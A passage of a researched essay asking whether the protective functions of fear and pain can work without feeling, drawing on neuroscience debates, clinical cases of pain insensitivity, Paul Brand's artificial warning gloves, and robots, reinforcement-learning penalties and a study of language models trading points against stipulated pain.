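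Even if none of these cases involved feeling, each covers only one or two of pain's functions, often in a reduced form. Grau's rats learned to hold up a leg, but a disconnected spinal cord could never learn which room to avoid, because it gets no signals from the eyes. The former opioid users worked for a reward and had no injury to guard. A woman with toothache chews on the other side, cancels dinner, rings the dentist and tells him which tooth it is, all because of the same pain. If unfelt processes can do each of these things in different creatures, it doesn't follow that a single unfelt state could do them all in her.

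## Can fear do its work unfelt?

A woman walking through long grass sees a snake, jumps back and feels afraid. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks that the sight of the snake caused both the jump and the fear, by different routes through her brain, whereas most people would say that she jumped because she was afraid. If LeDoux is right, some of the behavior we attribute to fear doesn't depend on the feeling, even in people who do feel afraid.

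### Two routes from the snake

LeDoux spent decades studying how rats learn that a signal, such as a tone, comes before a shock. Once a rat has learned this, the signal makes it freeze and changes the state of its body. He and others found that these responses depend on the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) describes the amygdala's pathways as a "defensive survival circuit", which detects threats and organises freezing, flight and bodily arousal without requiring feeling. The cortex also receives information about the threat and combines it with memories, knowledge and signals from the body. The result is fear, by which LeDoux means a person's conscious awareness that she is in danger.

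Researchers used to call the survival circuit the "fear system". LeDoux (2014) admitted that he had done so too, and called it a mistake that had caused much confusion. He points out that even bacteria move away from harmful molecules, which can be explained without fear. But people are afraid of losing their jobs or of what a doctor might tell them, and he doubts that any inborn state could account for such fears. He thinks all human fears depend on how a person interprets her situation.

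This view grew out of his early research with Michael Gazzaniga on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two halves. LeDoux and Gazzaniga concluded that people find reasons for actions that their brains started unconsciously, to make sense of what they did. The woman in the grass may be doing this when she says that fear made her jump.

### One system or two?

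Other researchers think the circuits that control defence also produce the feeling. According to Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”*, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp attributed both defensive behaviour and the experience of fear to the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain. He thought this was true of rats as well as people. If he was right, a device that closely copied these regions might also feel fear.

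In *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, Fanselow and Pennington (2018) propose that a "central fear generator", which includes the amygdala and perhaps other regions, drives behaviour, bodily arousal and feeling together. Damage downstream of the generator can still disrupt one effect and spare another. For example, damage to the hypothalamus can disrupt an animal's bodily response to a threat but leave its freezing intact.

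Fanselow and Pennington also argue that LeDoux's theory amounts to theirs. The cortical circuits that he says produce fear also handle ordinary memories, such as what someone had for breakfast. In his diagrams, only the signal from the survival circuit distinguishes fear from such memories. LeDoux denies that the signal is necessary, because he thinks memory can fill in what is missing when someone is afraid but her body is calm.

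In Scientific American's *On the Nature of Fear*, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs defines fear as the state that explains all the effects of a threat on an animal's thought and behaviour. This state differs from a reflex because it persists, varies in strength, changes with learning and generalises to new situations. Adolphs takes no position on how it relates to the feeling of fear, and separates the two so that researchers can study fear in animals. "Unfelt fear" is therefore not a contradiction under his definition, whereas "unfelt pain" is one in standard medical usage. But the definition can't settle whether a state with all of those effects ever occurs without the feeling.

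In the same discussion, Fanselow says that every feeling of fear changes what an animal does, because evolution would have eliminated feelings that used energy and did nothing. Like James's argument about pain, this leaves open whether an unfelt state could have changed behavior in the same way.

### Faces in the blind half of the visual field

Damage to the brain's visual areas can leave someone with healthy eyes unable to see anything on one side. *Right Hemisphere Dominance for Unconscious Emotionally Salient Stimuli* reviews experiments on such patients. When researchers showed them faces on the blind side, the patients could only guess at the emotion, or even at whether anything was there. The researchers then asked them to judge the emotion of faces on the side they could see, while other faces appeared on the blind side. The patients responded faster if the unseen face was fearful,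 but not if it was happy or neutral.

The signal may reach the amygdala without passing through the visual cortex. The proposed route starts in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from the eyes, and passes through the pulvinar, part of the thalamus. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* provides some support, because damage to the pulvinar interfered with patients' responses to unseen fearful faces. The fibres along this route also survive in people with affective blindsight, who can respond to the emotion in a face they can't consciously see.

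The route may carry information about more than fearful expressions. In *The Superior Colliculus and Amygdala Support Evaluation of Face Trait in Blindsight*, researchers scanned patients while showing them neutral faces that varied in how trustworthy or dominant they looked. The connection between the superior colliculus and the amygdala was critical to how well patients judged the faces they couldn't see.

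LeDoux adds that patients with blindsight respond to threats without reporting any fear. Healthy people do the same when researchers hide a threatening picture by masking it, and they still report no feeling when pressed. Some researchers doubt that masking always works, according to *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli*.

Fanselow and Pennington think a single generator can explain these results. A feeling might need a stronger signal from the generator than a change in heart rate does, so a hidden picture could produce a signal strong enough to affect the body but too weak to frighten anyone. This is plausible, since a photograph of a frightened face hardly frightens people even when they see it clearly. It would be much harder to explain an unseen threat that made someone's heart pound as if she were in great danger while she felt nothing.

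They also say they know of no case of felt fear without a bodily or behavioural response. But Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, who include LeDoux, cite patients who report strong fear while their heart rate or sweating is normal or even low. At best, people's reports share about 27 or 28% of their variance with other measures of fear, a correlation of about 0.53. Two inaccurate measures of a single state would also disagree, so that figure doesn't settle the dispute. Beta-blockers are better evidence for separate systems, because they can slow a racing heart and steady trembling hands without necessarily making people feel less anxious.

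### Hidden faces and a fruit drink

The patients' faster responses don't show whether an unfelt reaction can change a decision. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger tested this in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (2005). They asked 39 students to say whether faces on a screen were male or female. Just before each face, an angry, neutral or happy one appeared for 16 milliseconds. In a separate test, the students picked the hidden face from a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

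After eight of these trials, the students rated their mood and helped themselves to a fruit drink, in either order. Unknown to them, an electronic scale recorded how much they poured and drank. The hidden faces affected only thirsty students. These are the estimates for a student well above average in thirst:

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk | Mood, from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
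| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank almost four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones. Their moods didn't differ reliably between the two conditions, and the small differences were in the wrong direction to explain the drinking.

In a second experiment, 29 students took one sip and rated 20 feelings, including how scared and irritable they were. Thirsty students who tasted the drink straight after seeing the faces were willing to pay about 38 cents for a can after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. The faces had no clear effect on any of the feelings. In a later chapter, *Emotion, consciousness, and social behavior*, Winkielman, Berridge and Sher (2011) argue that some emotions are truly "unfelt".

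Both experiments were small, so they could easily have missed a slight change in mood. The effects were also fragile. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the same students with the opposite expression, the hidden faces no longer made any difference, perhaps because the students had got used to them. In the second experiment, students who filled in the mood questionnaire before tasting the drink offered about the same price whichever faces they had been shown. The faces therefore changed the price only among students whose feelings the researchers had not measured immediately.

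If the result holds, an unfelt reaction can make people more cautious about an unfamiliar drink, as fear does. But Winkielman and colleagues were looking for a general good or bad reaction, not fear. The students also knew they were thirsty and could see and taste the drink, so only one influence on their decision was hidden.

### Weakening a threat response without facing the threat

Exposure therapy helps people overcome a fear by confronting them with what they fear. Many patients find this so unpleasant that they drop out. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* reviews an alternative, decoded neurofeedback. A computer program first identifies the pattern of brain activity associated with the feared thing, such as an animal. The person then lies in a scanner without seeing the animal and gets feedback on how closely her brain activity matches that pattern.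 She learns to produce the pattern without knowing what it represents.

This training has reduced threat responses in people who were not psychiatric patients. Researchers don't fully understand why it works. Repeating the pattern may act as a kind of exposure, or the brain may come to associate the pattern with the rewards the person gets for producing it. In the second case, a pleasant feeling might contribute to the effect. The training also weakens a defence, so it can't show that an unfelt defence would protect someone as well as fear does.

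*Implicit but not explicit extinction to threat‐conditioned stimulus prevents spontaneous recovery* reports a related experiment. People saw two faces, each paired with a mild shock to the wrist on 75% of trials. The next day, one group saw one of these faces repeatedly without shocks. Another group got the same treatment, but flashing patterns kept them from seeing the face. A day later, the startle response to the face was weaker after the hidden exposure but not after the visible exposure. The hidden exposure did not reduce sweating or how strongly people expected a shock. The result for expectation matters for fear's wider role, because people's plans depend on what they expect to happen.

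### Patients without a working amygdala

S.M. is a woman with damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain. Researchers showed her live snakes and spiders, took her round a haunted house and played her frightening films. She showed no fear and never reported feeling more than a minimal amount. Fanselow and Pennington take this as evidence that the amygdala contributes to both fearful behaviour and the feeling of fear.

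LeDoux replies that people with this kind of damage can still feel afraid. The clearest cases involve carbon dioxide. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) had 64 healthy people inhale mixtures containing 0, 9, 17.5 and 35% of the gas, and people felt worse at higher concentrations. A single deep breath of the strongest mixture can cause intense anxiety, a racing heart and breathlessness. But healthy people rarely have a full panic attack, according to *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation* (2026).

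*Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* notes that people with damage to both amygdalae also respond strongly to the 35% carbon dioxide mixture, in both their feelings and their bodies. They even seem to panic more often than other people. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* suggests that a healthy amygdala may help prevent panic.

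These patients show that people can feel terror without an amygdala, which counts against the popular idea that it is the brain's fear centre. Fanselow and Pennington can accept this because they think responses to the most immediate threats, such as suffocation, depend more on the periaqueductal grey. They also point out that the patients' bodily responses survived along with the feeling.

Neither kind of case shows defence without feeling. S.M. had neither the defensive responses nor the fear when faced with snakes, while the patients who inhaled carbon dioxide had both bodily arousal and fear. S.M. has also lived through many traumatic events, and *The risks of unconcern* reviews other harms that can follow from low sensitivity to threat. But S.M., like people with congenital analgesia, lacks the protective responses as well as the feeling.

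### Drugs that calm rats

LeDoux also cites the disappointing history of anxiety drugs. Companies usually test these drugs on rodents, hoping that whatever makes a rat less timid will make a person less afraid. This would make sense if one circuit produced both the behaviour and the feeling. But decades of research have produced few better treatments. Newer drugs work at best as well as older ones, though they may have fewer side effects, and companies have cut their funding for this research.

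LeDoux thinks the drugs reduce avoidance and bodily arousal in people, as they did in rats. He accepts that some of them also make some people feel better, but suggests this may happen indirectly, because a calmer body is less alarming or because sedatives such as benzodiazepines dull all emotions.

Fanselow and Pennington reply that animal research has predicted human results quite well, including for benzodiazepines. Researchers hoped that another drug, D-cycloserine, would help patients unlearn their fears. Its results in patients were mixed, as they had been in animals. Exposure therapy came from experiments on dogs and rats.

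Fear and anxiety disorders remain hard to treat. According to *Mapping memory at scale* (2026), about 40 to 60% of patients don't recover fully after a first course of psychotherapy or medication, and D-cycloserine has given inconsistent results in trials. Scientists still test drugs on animals that appear frightened, though some now choose their words more carefully. *Psilocybin Enhances Cued Fear Extinction and Extinction Recall* (2025), a study of mice, puts "fear" in quotation marks and describes it as a response to an immediate threat.

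Drugs can fail in people for many reasons, including differences between human and rodent brains, so this history is weak evidence about where fear comes from. At most, it shows that a drug's calming effect on an animal's behaviour doesn't reliably predict whether it will relieve a person's distress.

### A flood next week

Fear also has slower effects. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes a system of defences that starts before any threat appears. People imagine dangers they might meet, plan for them and make their surroundings safer. If a possible threat appears, they attend to it, judge how serious it is, predict what it will do and look for safety.

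The experiments with hidden faces cover some of the quick responses, including bodily arousal and perhaps the first shift of attention. There is also some evidence that avoidance can continue without fear. *Avoidance learning* describes an experiment by Solomon and colleagues in which dogs learned to jump a barrier when a buzzer warned of a shock. Sounding the buzzer repeatedly without shocks usually reduces fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped. In similar experiments, animals' heart rates rose early in training and returned to normal once they could reliably avoid the shock. But the dogs may have needed fear to learn the jump, and they could not report whether they were still afraid.

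None of these experiments covers what people do about a distant danger, and hidden faces have not been shown to produce such behaviour. For example, someone who hears that her street may flood next week moves her car, tells a neighbour why she is worried and asks him to help with the sandbags.

Perhaps she could do it all without feeling afraid. People calmly put on seat belts every day because they know that crashes happen. This example may be enough to support Pearce, who wants to remove bad feelings and keep the thinking. But it doesn't show that a creature with no experience at all could take the same precautions, because people who put on seat belts are conscious of the danger.

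LeDoux's theory is compatible with that stronger claim. He thinks the brain unconsciously builds a model of the situation and a kind of narration, and that the narration produces both the experience and, through separate circuits, what the person says about it. If so, the woman's explanation to her neighbour doesn't come from her feeling of fear, and a system without the final step to experience might give the same explanation. But LeDoux also thinks consciousness makes new kinds of control possible, and in people he connects it with the ability to anticipate possible futures. He calls these ideas highly speculative, and we can't infer from them which precautions the woman would stop taking if she felt nothing.

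The case that an unfelt state could replace the felt one is stronger for fear than for pain, at least for quick defensive reactions. Much of the evidence that people can pull away from harm without feeling it comes from patients who have severed spinal cords or are under anaesthesia. The evidence about fear comes partly from people who are awake and can say what they feel, although they might have faint feelings that they don't report.

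Fear may also be easier to replace than pain because it concerns harm that hasn't happened yet. Someone can prepare for a flood after hearing a weather forecast or a friend's warning, whether or not she is afraid. If she breaks her ankle, she has to adjust how she walks at every step for weeks, and information that could replace the pain is harder to find.

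## What happens when pain stops hurting or is replaced by an artificial warning?

In 1928 Paul Schilder and his colleague Stengel described a woman who barely reacted when someone pricked her, pinched her or hit her with a hard object. She never pulled her arm back with any force, turned away or tried to avoid the person doing it. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body but couldn't recognise what was unpleasant about a painful one, and she also injured herself.

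Her condition, pain asymbolia, seems at first to remove the hurt from pain and leave the rest, so it looks like a natural test of what the hurt is for.

### Pain that no longer matters

Doctors have reported only about 30 cases of pain asymbolia. Schilder described eleven between 1928 and 1930, and a German paper, *Pain asymbolia*, suggests that the condition may be more common than doctors assume. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues reported six patients who had it after strokes. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, these patients didn't withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. They also didn't respond normally to threatening gestures, and five ignored spoken threats. None of this seemed to worry them, and they seemed unable to learn how to escape or protect themselves.

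The patients could still identify a stimulus as painful, so they had kept nociception and some ability to report it. But they no longer withdrew from the stimulus, learned from it or wanted the pain to stop. Moncoucy and colleagues conclude that pain protects people through its unpleasantness. In their view, a reflex can move a hand off a stove, but without an unpleasant experience afterwards the person has no reason to care about the stove next time.

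The loss of withdrawal in patients with asymbolia is a problem for this reading. Rats and people with severed spinal cords still pull a leg away from harm, presumably without feeling anything, so withdrawal doesn't require an unpleasant feeling. If patients with asymbolia don't pull away, either the pricks and pinches were too mild to set off the reflex or the brain damage disrupted more than the unpleasantness.

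The patients' indifference to threats suggests that they have lost more than the unpleasantness of pain. A raised fist doesn't hurt, so a person who had lost only that should still duck. *Pain suffering and the self* says that patients feel detached from their pain, as if damage to the body didn't matter to them, and notes that people have compared this to dissociation. Perhaps they have stopped treating harm to their bodies as their own concern, which would explain both why pain isn't unpleasant to them and why they don't protect themselves.

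A stroke patient in Germany had almost the opposite problem. Damage to his somatosensory cortex, which handles sensations from the skin, left him unable to feel heat normally on one side, according to the essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. When researchers heated a spot on his affected arm enough, he became agitated and reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in the arm, but he rejected words such as "burning" and even "slight pain". His case and the asymbolia cases suggest that the urge to get away goes with pain's unpleasantness rather than its sensory side.

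Pearce's claim is still untested, because nobody in these reports had the protective effects of pain without the experience of it. People with asymbolia have some of the experience but lack the protective effects.

### Surgery on the cingulate cortex

The anterior cingulate cortex lies on the inner surface of each half of the brain. In the early 1950s doctors noticed that some patients with extensive damage there seemed indifferent to pain. These patients also had akinetic mutism, meaning they were awake but hardly moved or spoke, so they may have been indifferent to nearly everything. Surgeons soon began treating chronic pain that nothing else relieved by destroying small parts of the region, an operation called cingulotomy. After the operation, most patients still felt pain but were less distressed by it.

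Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, review this evidence and find it weak. Most of the early studies had no proper control group. In a later study, most patients reported mild improvement after a year and brooded less about their pain, but still had a lot of pain. Only two studies measured how a patient responded to painful heat or cold after the operation, and in both the patient rated it as more intense and more unpleasant than before.

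Feinstein and colleagues also tested a man they call Roger. A viral infection at 28 had destroyed his amygdala on both sides, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and 90% of his insula, a region that many researchers link to the unpleasantness of pain. The neurologist Norman Geschwind had proposed that asymbolia occurs when damage near the insula cuts the amygdala off from the areas that process bodily sensations. If he was right, Roger should have had asymbolia.

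A 55-year-old man who was missing brain regions linked to pain put a hand in water at 0°C on four separate days and kept it there as long as he could bear. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His pain ratings reached the top of the scale on three of the four days, and he found the pain extremely unpleasant as well as intense. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that the missing regions may do more to regulate pain than to produce it.

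Roger is one man, and his brain had 27 years to adapt, whereas Berthier's patients were tested soon after their strokes. The patients' brain damage also often spread beyond the insula, and no study has reproduced the finding. The behaviour of people with asymbolia is well described, but nobody knows exactly what the damage removes, so a surgeon wouldn't know where to cut to remove only the hurt and see what else was lost with it.

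### Growing up without pain

People born with a disabled SCN9A gene lack both the pain signal and the feeling of pain. They can see a flame, feel a hand on their shoulder and learn from their parents that fire burns, but this isn't enough to keep them safe. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* mentions people without pain running on a broken leg and jumping off a roof to impress their friends, and claims that unnoticed injuries and poor planning are eventually fatal.

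Those two examples involve different failures. Someone who runs on a broken leg may not know that it is broken, because she can't see the bone and feels no pain that would prompt her to check. The boy on the roof can see the ground and knows that people break their legs by jumping, but he has never had a reason to mind. Even lying still can cause bed sores, and nobody can stay awake all the time to check whether to turn over.

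The same essay describes the Marsili family, who have a mutation that only partly damages their sense of pain. They feel pain, but only briefly. They have suffered broken bones and scars, though they have avoided the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. A short pain is presumably enough to make someone pull a hand off a stove, but it would be much less useful for a broken ankle, which needs protection for weeks.

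### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose case Pearce likes to cite, reached her sixties before anyone found out why she felt so little pain. FARSIGHT's *The Painless Future*, for which Pearce was interviewed, treats her condition and SCN9A insensitivity as the same, but they have different causes. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, found that she lacks a stretch of DNA in a gene called FAAH-OUT and carries a common variant of its neighbour, FAAH. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four other people. Other changes may also contribute, such as the reduced activity that *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* reports in a gene whose product removes the body's own opioids.

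Habib and colleagues describe a woman who had a hip replaced at 65 and a normally painful hand operation at 66. After the hip operation she rated her pain at zero out of ten every time except once, when she rated it one. She took some paracetamol, which she hadn't asked for, and a single dose of morphine, which made her vomit for two days. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she had never panicked, even in a recent road accident. They describe her as fit, active, talkative and happy, although she often forgets words and where she put her keys.

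Her life has been largely normal, but not because something else warned her of injuries as pain would have. Her hip had degenerated badly before the operation, and her right thumb was deformed, all without hurting. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds that as a child she broke her arm roller-skating and got no treatment until it had set at an odd angle. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled it, after her skin had started to burn, and smell couldn't warn her about a damaged joint. Her wounds heal quickly, though, and surgeons could replace what wore out.

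Cameron's case is therefore good evidence that a person with access to hospitals can live well with very little pain or anxiety. It is weaker evidence for Pearce's idea that dips in well-being could replace pain, because harmful things don't seem to lower her well-being. For example, she feels a "pleasant glow" when she eats Scotch bonnet chillies, which burn most people's mouths.

### Brand's gloves and socks

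The surgeon Paul Brand spent years working with people who had lost feeling through leprosy. When he began, doctors thought the disease made flesh rot and fall off. According to Hektoen International (2017), he noticed that his patients walked on badly wounded feet and put their hands into live coals without flinching. He came to think that leprosy damaged their nerves, and that they then lost fingers and toes to injuries and infections they hadn't felt. The loss of fingers and toes was therefore preventable, according to the International Leprosy Association's account of his work.

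Yancey (2003), in *God's Astounding Laws of Nature*, reprints a 1978 interview in which Brand says some of his patients had lost all their toes just from wearing tight shoes, where anyone else would have taken the shoes off or walked differently. He estimated that 19 out of 20 people who can't feel pain have some deformity or loss of function, compared with about one in a hundred ordinary hands.

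Brand and a team of engineers tried to build these patients an artificial pain system, using gloves and socks with sensors that measured heat and pressure. When the electronics detected too much pressure on a finger, for example, they warned the wearer, who then had to stop what he was doing.

The last stage failed. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which summarises Brand's own account, says that patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on with the job had an immediate benefit. The harm the warnings were meant to prevent would come only later.

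Pfeiffer, Rhode and Fabric had already built a warning device for numb hands, described in *An experimental device to provide substitute tactile sensation from the anaesthetic hand* (1969). It used flexible sensors containing mercury to measure the pressure at the fingers, and turned the pressure into a tone whose pitch depended on it. A tone like this can help someone judge how hard she is gripping a cup if she wants to know, but it doesn't give her any new reason to loosen her grip.

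Brand's team added electric shocks. A shock is unpleasant immediately, so it gave the wearer a reason to stop even if they didn't care about an infection next month. But Brand saw a patient get a shock for turning a screwdriver too hard, switch the system off and carry on. Other patients did the same and switched it back on afterwards, so they evidently wanted the protection, just not during that job. Brand concluded that a useful system would have no switch, or one out of the patient's reach.

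He gave up for other reasons too. The parts broke after a few hundred uses, and the body needs each of its pain cells to work millions of times. The limits were also hard to set. Brand pointed out that an eyelash on the eye is enough to make someone blink, while the sole of the foot has to tolerate pounding all day. Duration matters too, because the pressure of a tight shoe can be harmless for a minute but kill a toe if it lasts all day. These are serious engineering problems, but better parts and measurements might solve them, and they have nothing to do with feeling.

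Both versions of Brand's system depended on consciousness, so neither was an insentient substitute for pain. The ordinary warnings didn't hurt, but the wearer had to notice them. The shocks did hurt, and they must have reached a part of the body that still had feeling, or the patient would have had no reason to switch them off. In effect, Brand replaced the nociceptors but still relied on pain felt elsewhere in the body. His results show that people ignore a warning when they have a reason to and the warning isn't unpleasant. He never tried a signal that changed what people did without their feeling it.

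### Does a signal have to hurt to be insistent?

The injuries of people with asymbolia or a disabled SCN9A gene show that something has to fill pain's role, but not that it has to be a feeling, because nothing took over that role in these people. To show that only a feeling could fill it, someone would have to test a replacement that matched pain in everything except feeling and find that it failed.

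*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason why a warning that doesn't hurt might fail. People plan badly, so they need a penalty they can't leave out of their plans or dismiss like a pop-up on a computer. Without one, someone curious about cutting off a hand might do it. The essay accepts that pain that doesn't hurt is logically possible, but claims it would be impractical because people would treat it as just another tickle.

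Like the remark about junk food on McGinn's blog, this supports the need for an insistent signal but not for a felt one. The essay connects insistence with feeling by saying that "the motivation itself is the qualia of pain". If that is right, an engineer who gave a creature a penalty it couldn't dismiss would have given it pain, as many functionalists would say. Otherwise, the essay gives no reason to think that an unfelt penalty would work badly.

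Breathing shows that the body can enforce a protective behavior without relying on the person's motivation. As the essay points out, people can starve themselves to death but can't kill themselves by refusing to breathe, except in a rare and dangerous condition. Holding one's breath becomes unpleasant, but someone who held her breath until she fainted would start breathing again while unconscious, so the final safeguard doesn't depend on her feeling discomfort.

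### Dips in well-being

Pearce's gentler design would keep people feeling good all the time and warn them of harm by making them feel slightly less good. He told Dvorsky that sex already works this way, with sensitive lovers responding to peaks and dips in pleasure while enjoying themselves throughout.

That example involves small adjustments by people with nothing more urgent to do. Brand's patients ignored their warnings when they had a job to finish, and a cheerful person using a screwdriver might ignore a slight dip in the same way. A deeper dip would be harder to ignore, but one deep enough to make someone let go of a pan mid-sentence would have to seize her attention as pain does. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes Lenhart Schubert's similar worry about robots. If a robot whose rewards were all positive still yelled for help when injured, he writes, it would seem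 that the pain hadn't been banished after all.

Schubert also warns that a creature rewarded for escaping danger might seek danger to get the reward. Suppose someone's well-being is normally 10 and falls to 4 for two minutes after a burn. If she is motivated by the rise in well-being as she recovers, each burn earns her 6 points. Pearce's design would therefore have to motivate people by their total well-being over time. Ten ordinary minutes would then be worth 100 points and ten minutes with a burn 88, which gives her a reason to be careful.

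The essay's main objection is to a mind that enjoys whatever its plan requires. Such a mind would run happily across burning sand towards an oasis, and if the oasis didn't exist, nothing would prompt it to stop. Pearce's design can avoid this because well-being would depend on the state of the body, so burnt feet would make the run less enjoyable even if the plan required it.

Even if this design worked perfectly, it wouldn't show that something unfeeling can fill pain's role, because a dip in well-being is still a feeling.

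### A hand that moves by itself

Pearce's more radical design aims to replace pain with a system that feels nothing. Sensors would detect a hot stove, and a prosthesis would pull the hand back before any injury and without pain. This would remove the stage at which Brand's system failed, because the wearer wouldn't need to notice a warning or have a reason to obey it.

Pain does more than trigger withdrawal. A person walking in a tight shoe cannot protect her foot by pulling it away. A device that protected it would have to change how she walked, or stop her from walking until she changed her shoes. A brace could keep weight off a broken ankle. Each addition would protect her better but give her less control over her own body.

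Pearce expects this complaint. He told Dvorsky that such devices would presumably have manual overrides, so that people wouldn't feel they had lost control, and he mentioned an override again when he spoke to FARSIGHT. But an override brings back the man with the screwdriver. Four situations show what is at stake:

| | No override | Override at any time | Ordinary pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hand drifts towards a stove | Pulls back | Pulls back | Pulls back |
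| A cook carries a hot dish to the table | Drops it | Carries it | Usually carries it |
| A man forces a stiff screw | Lets go | Carries on and may injure himself | Usually stops |
| A mother reaches into a fire for her child | Pulls back | Reaches the child | Usually reaches the child |

A warning device that the wearer cannot override protects her hand even when that means sacrificing other things she values. If she can override it without discomfort, she is unprotected whenever she is in a hurry. Pain works better than either design because people can act despite it, but it keeps hurting while they do, and usually hurts more as the damage gets worse.

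An engineer could try to copy this by letting the wearer override the device only until it has counted, say, 20 points of damage in a day. Carrying the dish adds 2 points a second for four seconds, which leaves her 12. If the screw adds 1 point a turn, her hand lets go after the twelfth turn. The counting involves no feeling, and the limit gives her a reason to save her points. But if the fire breaks out that evening, she has no points left to help her child. The engineer could add an emergency button, but a wearer could also press it just because he is in a hurry.

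The device could be programmed to judge what counts as an emergency. It would then need a measure of how much the child matters to her compared with her hand, updated as her priorities changed. That would be much closer to equivalence with pain, but it would also take more decisions away from her, which the override was supposed to prevent. In Pearce's version, the device withdraws the hand, while a conscious person still weighs the injury against her other priorities. Such a device could be an excellent substitute for the reflex, and perhaps for guarding, without showing that something without feeling could do the rest of what pain does.

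It would be unfair to require the device to be harder to override than pain is. Athletes ruin their careers by playing through injuries, and people have used opium against pain throughout recorded history. Brand thought the one legitimate complaint against pain was that nobody could switch it off, even when a dying patient could do nothing more about its cause. A good prosthesis could let that patient switch it off but strictly limit overrides by the man with the screwdriver.

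An artificial warning could also change what the wearer wants to do instead of controlling her muscles. An implant might make her less inclined to keep turning the screwdriver in proportion to the damage to her hand, while she felt nothing there. She could still carry on if the job mattered enough, as people in pain can. Nobody has built such an implant, and if someone did, it would be hard to tell whether her reluctance was a faint unpleasant feeling.

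## Do machines already have the function without the feeling?

Engineers already give machines penalties that make them less likely to risk damage. Pearce and others take robots as proof that something can perform the function of pain without feeling it. Their argument requires both that the machine performs this function and that it feels nothing. Each premise needs separate support, because the robots that most clearly feel nothing perform very little of the function.

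### Robots that pull back

In *Could a robot feel pain?*, Sharkey (2024) reviews robots that react to damage and concludes that engineers have mostly built reflexes. For example, Kuehn and Haddadin gave a robot arm an "artificial robot nervous system". A collision produces a series of spikes, like the firing of a nerve, and the arm reacts more strongly when the spikes come faster. Its strongest reaction is to back away from whatever it hit.

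Feng and Zeng's robot also learns. A black object hit the arm of a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and knocked it out of the position the robot had predicted. This activated a "pain" module, and the robot's network linked the module to the camera's view of the object. When the object appeared again, the robot avoided it. Because the robot moved before being hit again, it performed a simple version of one function of fear as well as of pain.

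Other robots only display signs of pain. Simroid, a robot patient for dentistry students, yelps and grimaces when they poke it too hard. Such displays affect people. In a workshop that Sharkey describes, participants refused to "torture and kill" robot dinosaurs, although they agreed that the toys were unfeeling machines. But the yelp has no further effects on Simroid, whereas a person with a sore tooth might chew on the other side or cancel dinner.

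### Penalties that teach

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. If its designers subtract points for damage, it learns to avoid damage, as the robot arm with the learned penalty did.

Suppose an agent loses 10 points each time it touches a hot plate, and after each touch it moves its estimate of the result halfway towards the actual result. The estimate starts at 0 and falls to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. The agent's counterpart of pain might be either the penalty or the prediction error, which is the gap between the result and the estimate.

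| Touch | Penalty | Estimate before the touch | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Second | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Third | −10 | −7.5 | −2.5 |
| Eleventh | −10 | −9.99 | −0.01 |

The prediction error drives the agent's learning, but it is a poor match for pain because it almost disappears once the agent expects the burn. Someone who knows that a stove is hot still feels pain when she touches it.

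The penalty stays the same size, but in a typical agent it only goes to the rule that adjusts the estimates. It doesn't directly interrupt what the agent is doing or make it protect a limb. After training, engineers can often remove the penalty, and the agent will still avoid the plate. A person who lost her sense of pain would also remember that stoves are hot, but she wouldn't notice a new injury. The penalty therefore serves one function of pain, teaching, while most of the others depend on what else the designers build.

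### Pain that a language model only reads about

Large language models learn to predict text from a huge amount of human writing, and they can describe pain in detail. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested whether pain would also affect such models' choices in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* The models chose between options that earned points, and the researchers told them that some options came with pain or pleasure of varying intensity.

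Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one trade-off, mostly choosing points when the stated pain or pleasure was mild and mostly giving up points once it passed a certain intensity. Llama 3.1-405b was somewhat sensitive to intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 put avoiding pain ahead of points however mild the pain was, but tended to prefer points to pleasure. All these models are at least two years old, and newer ones may choose differently.

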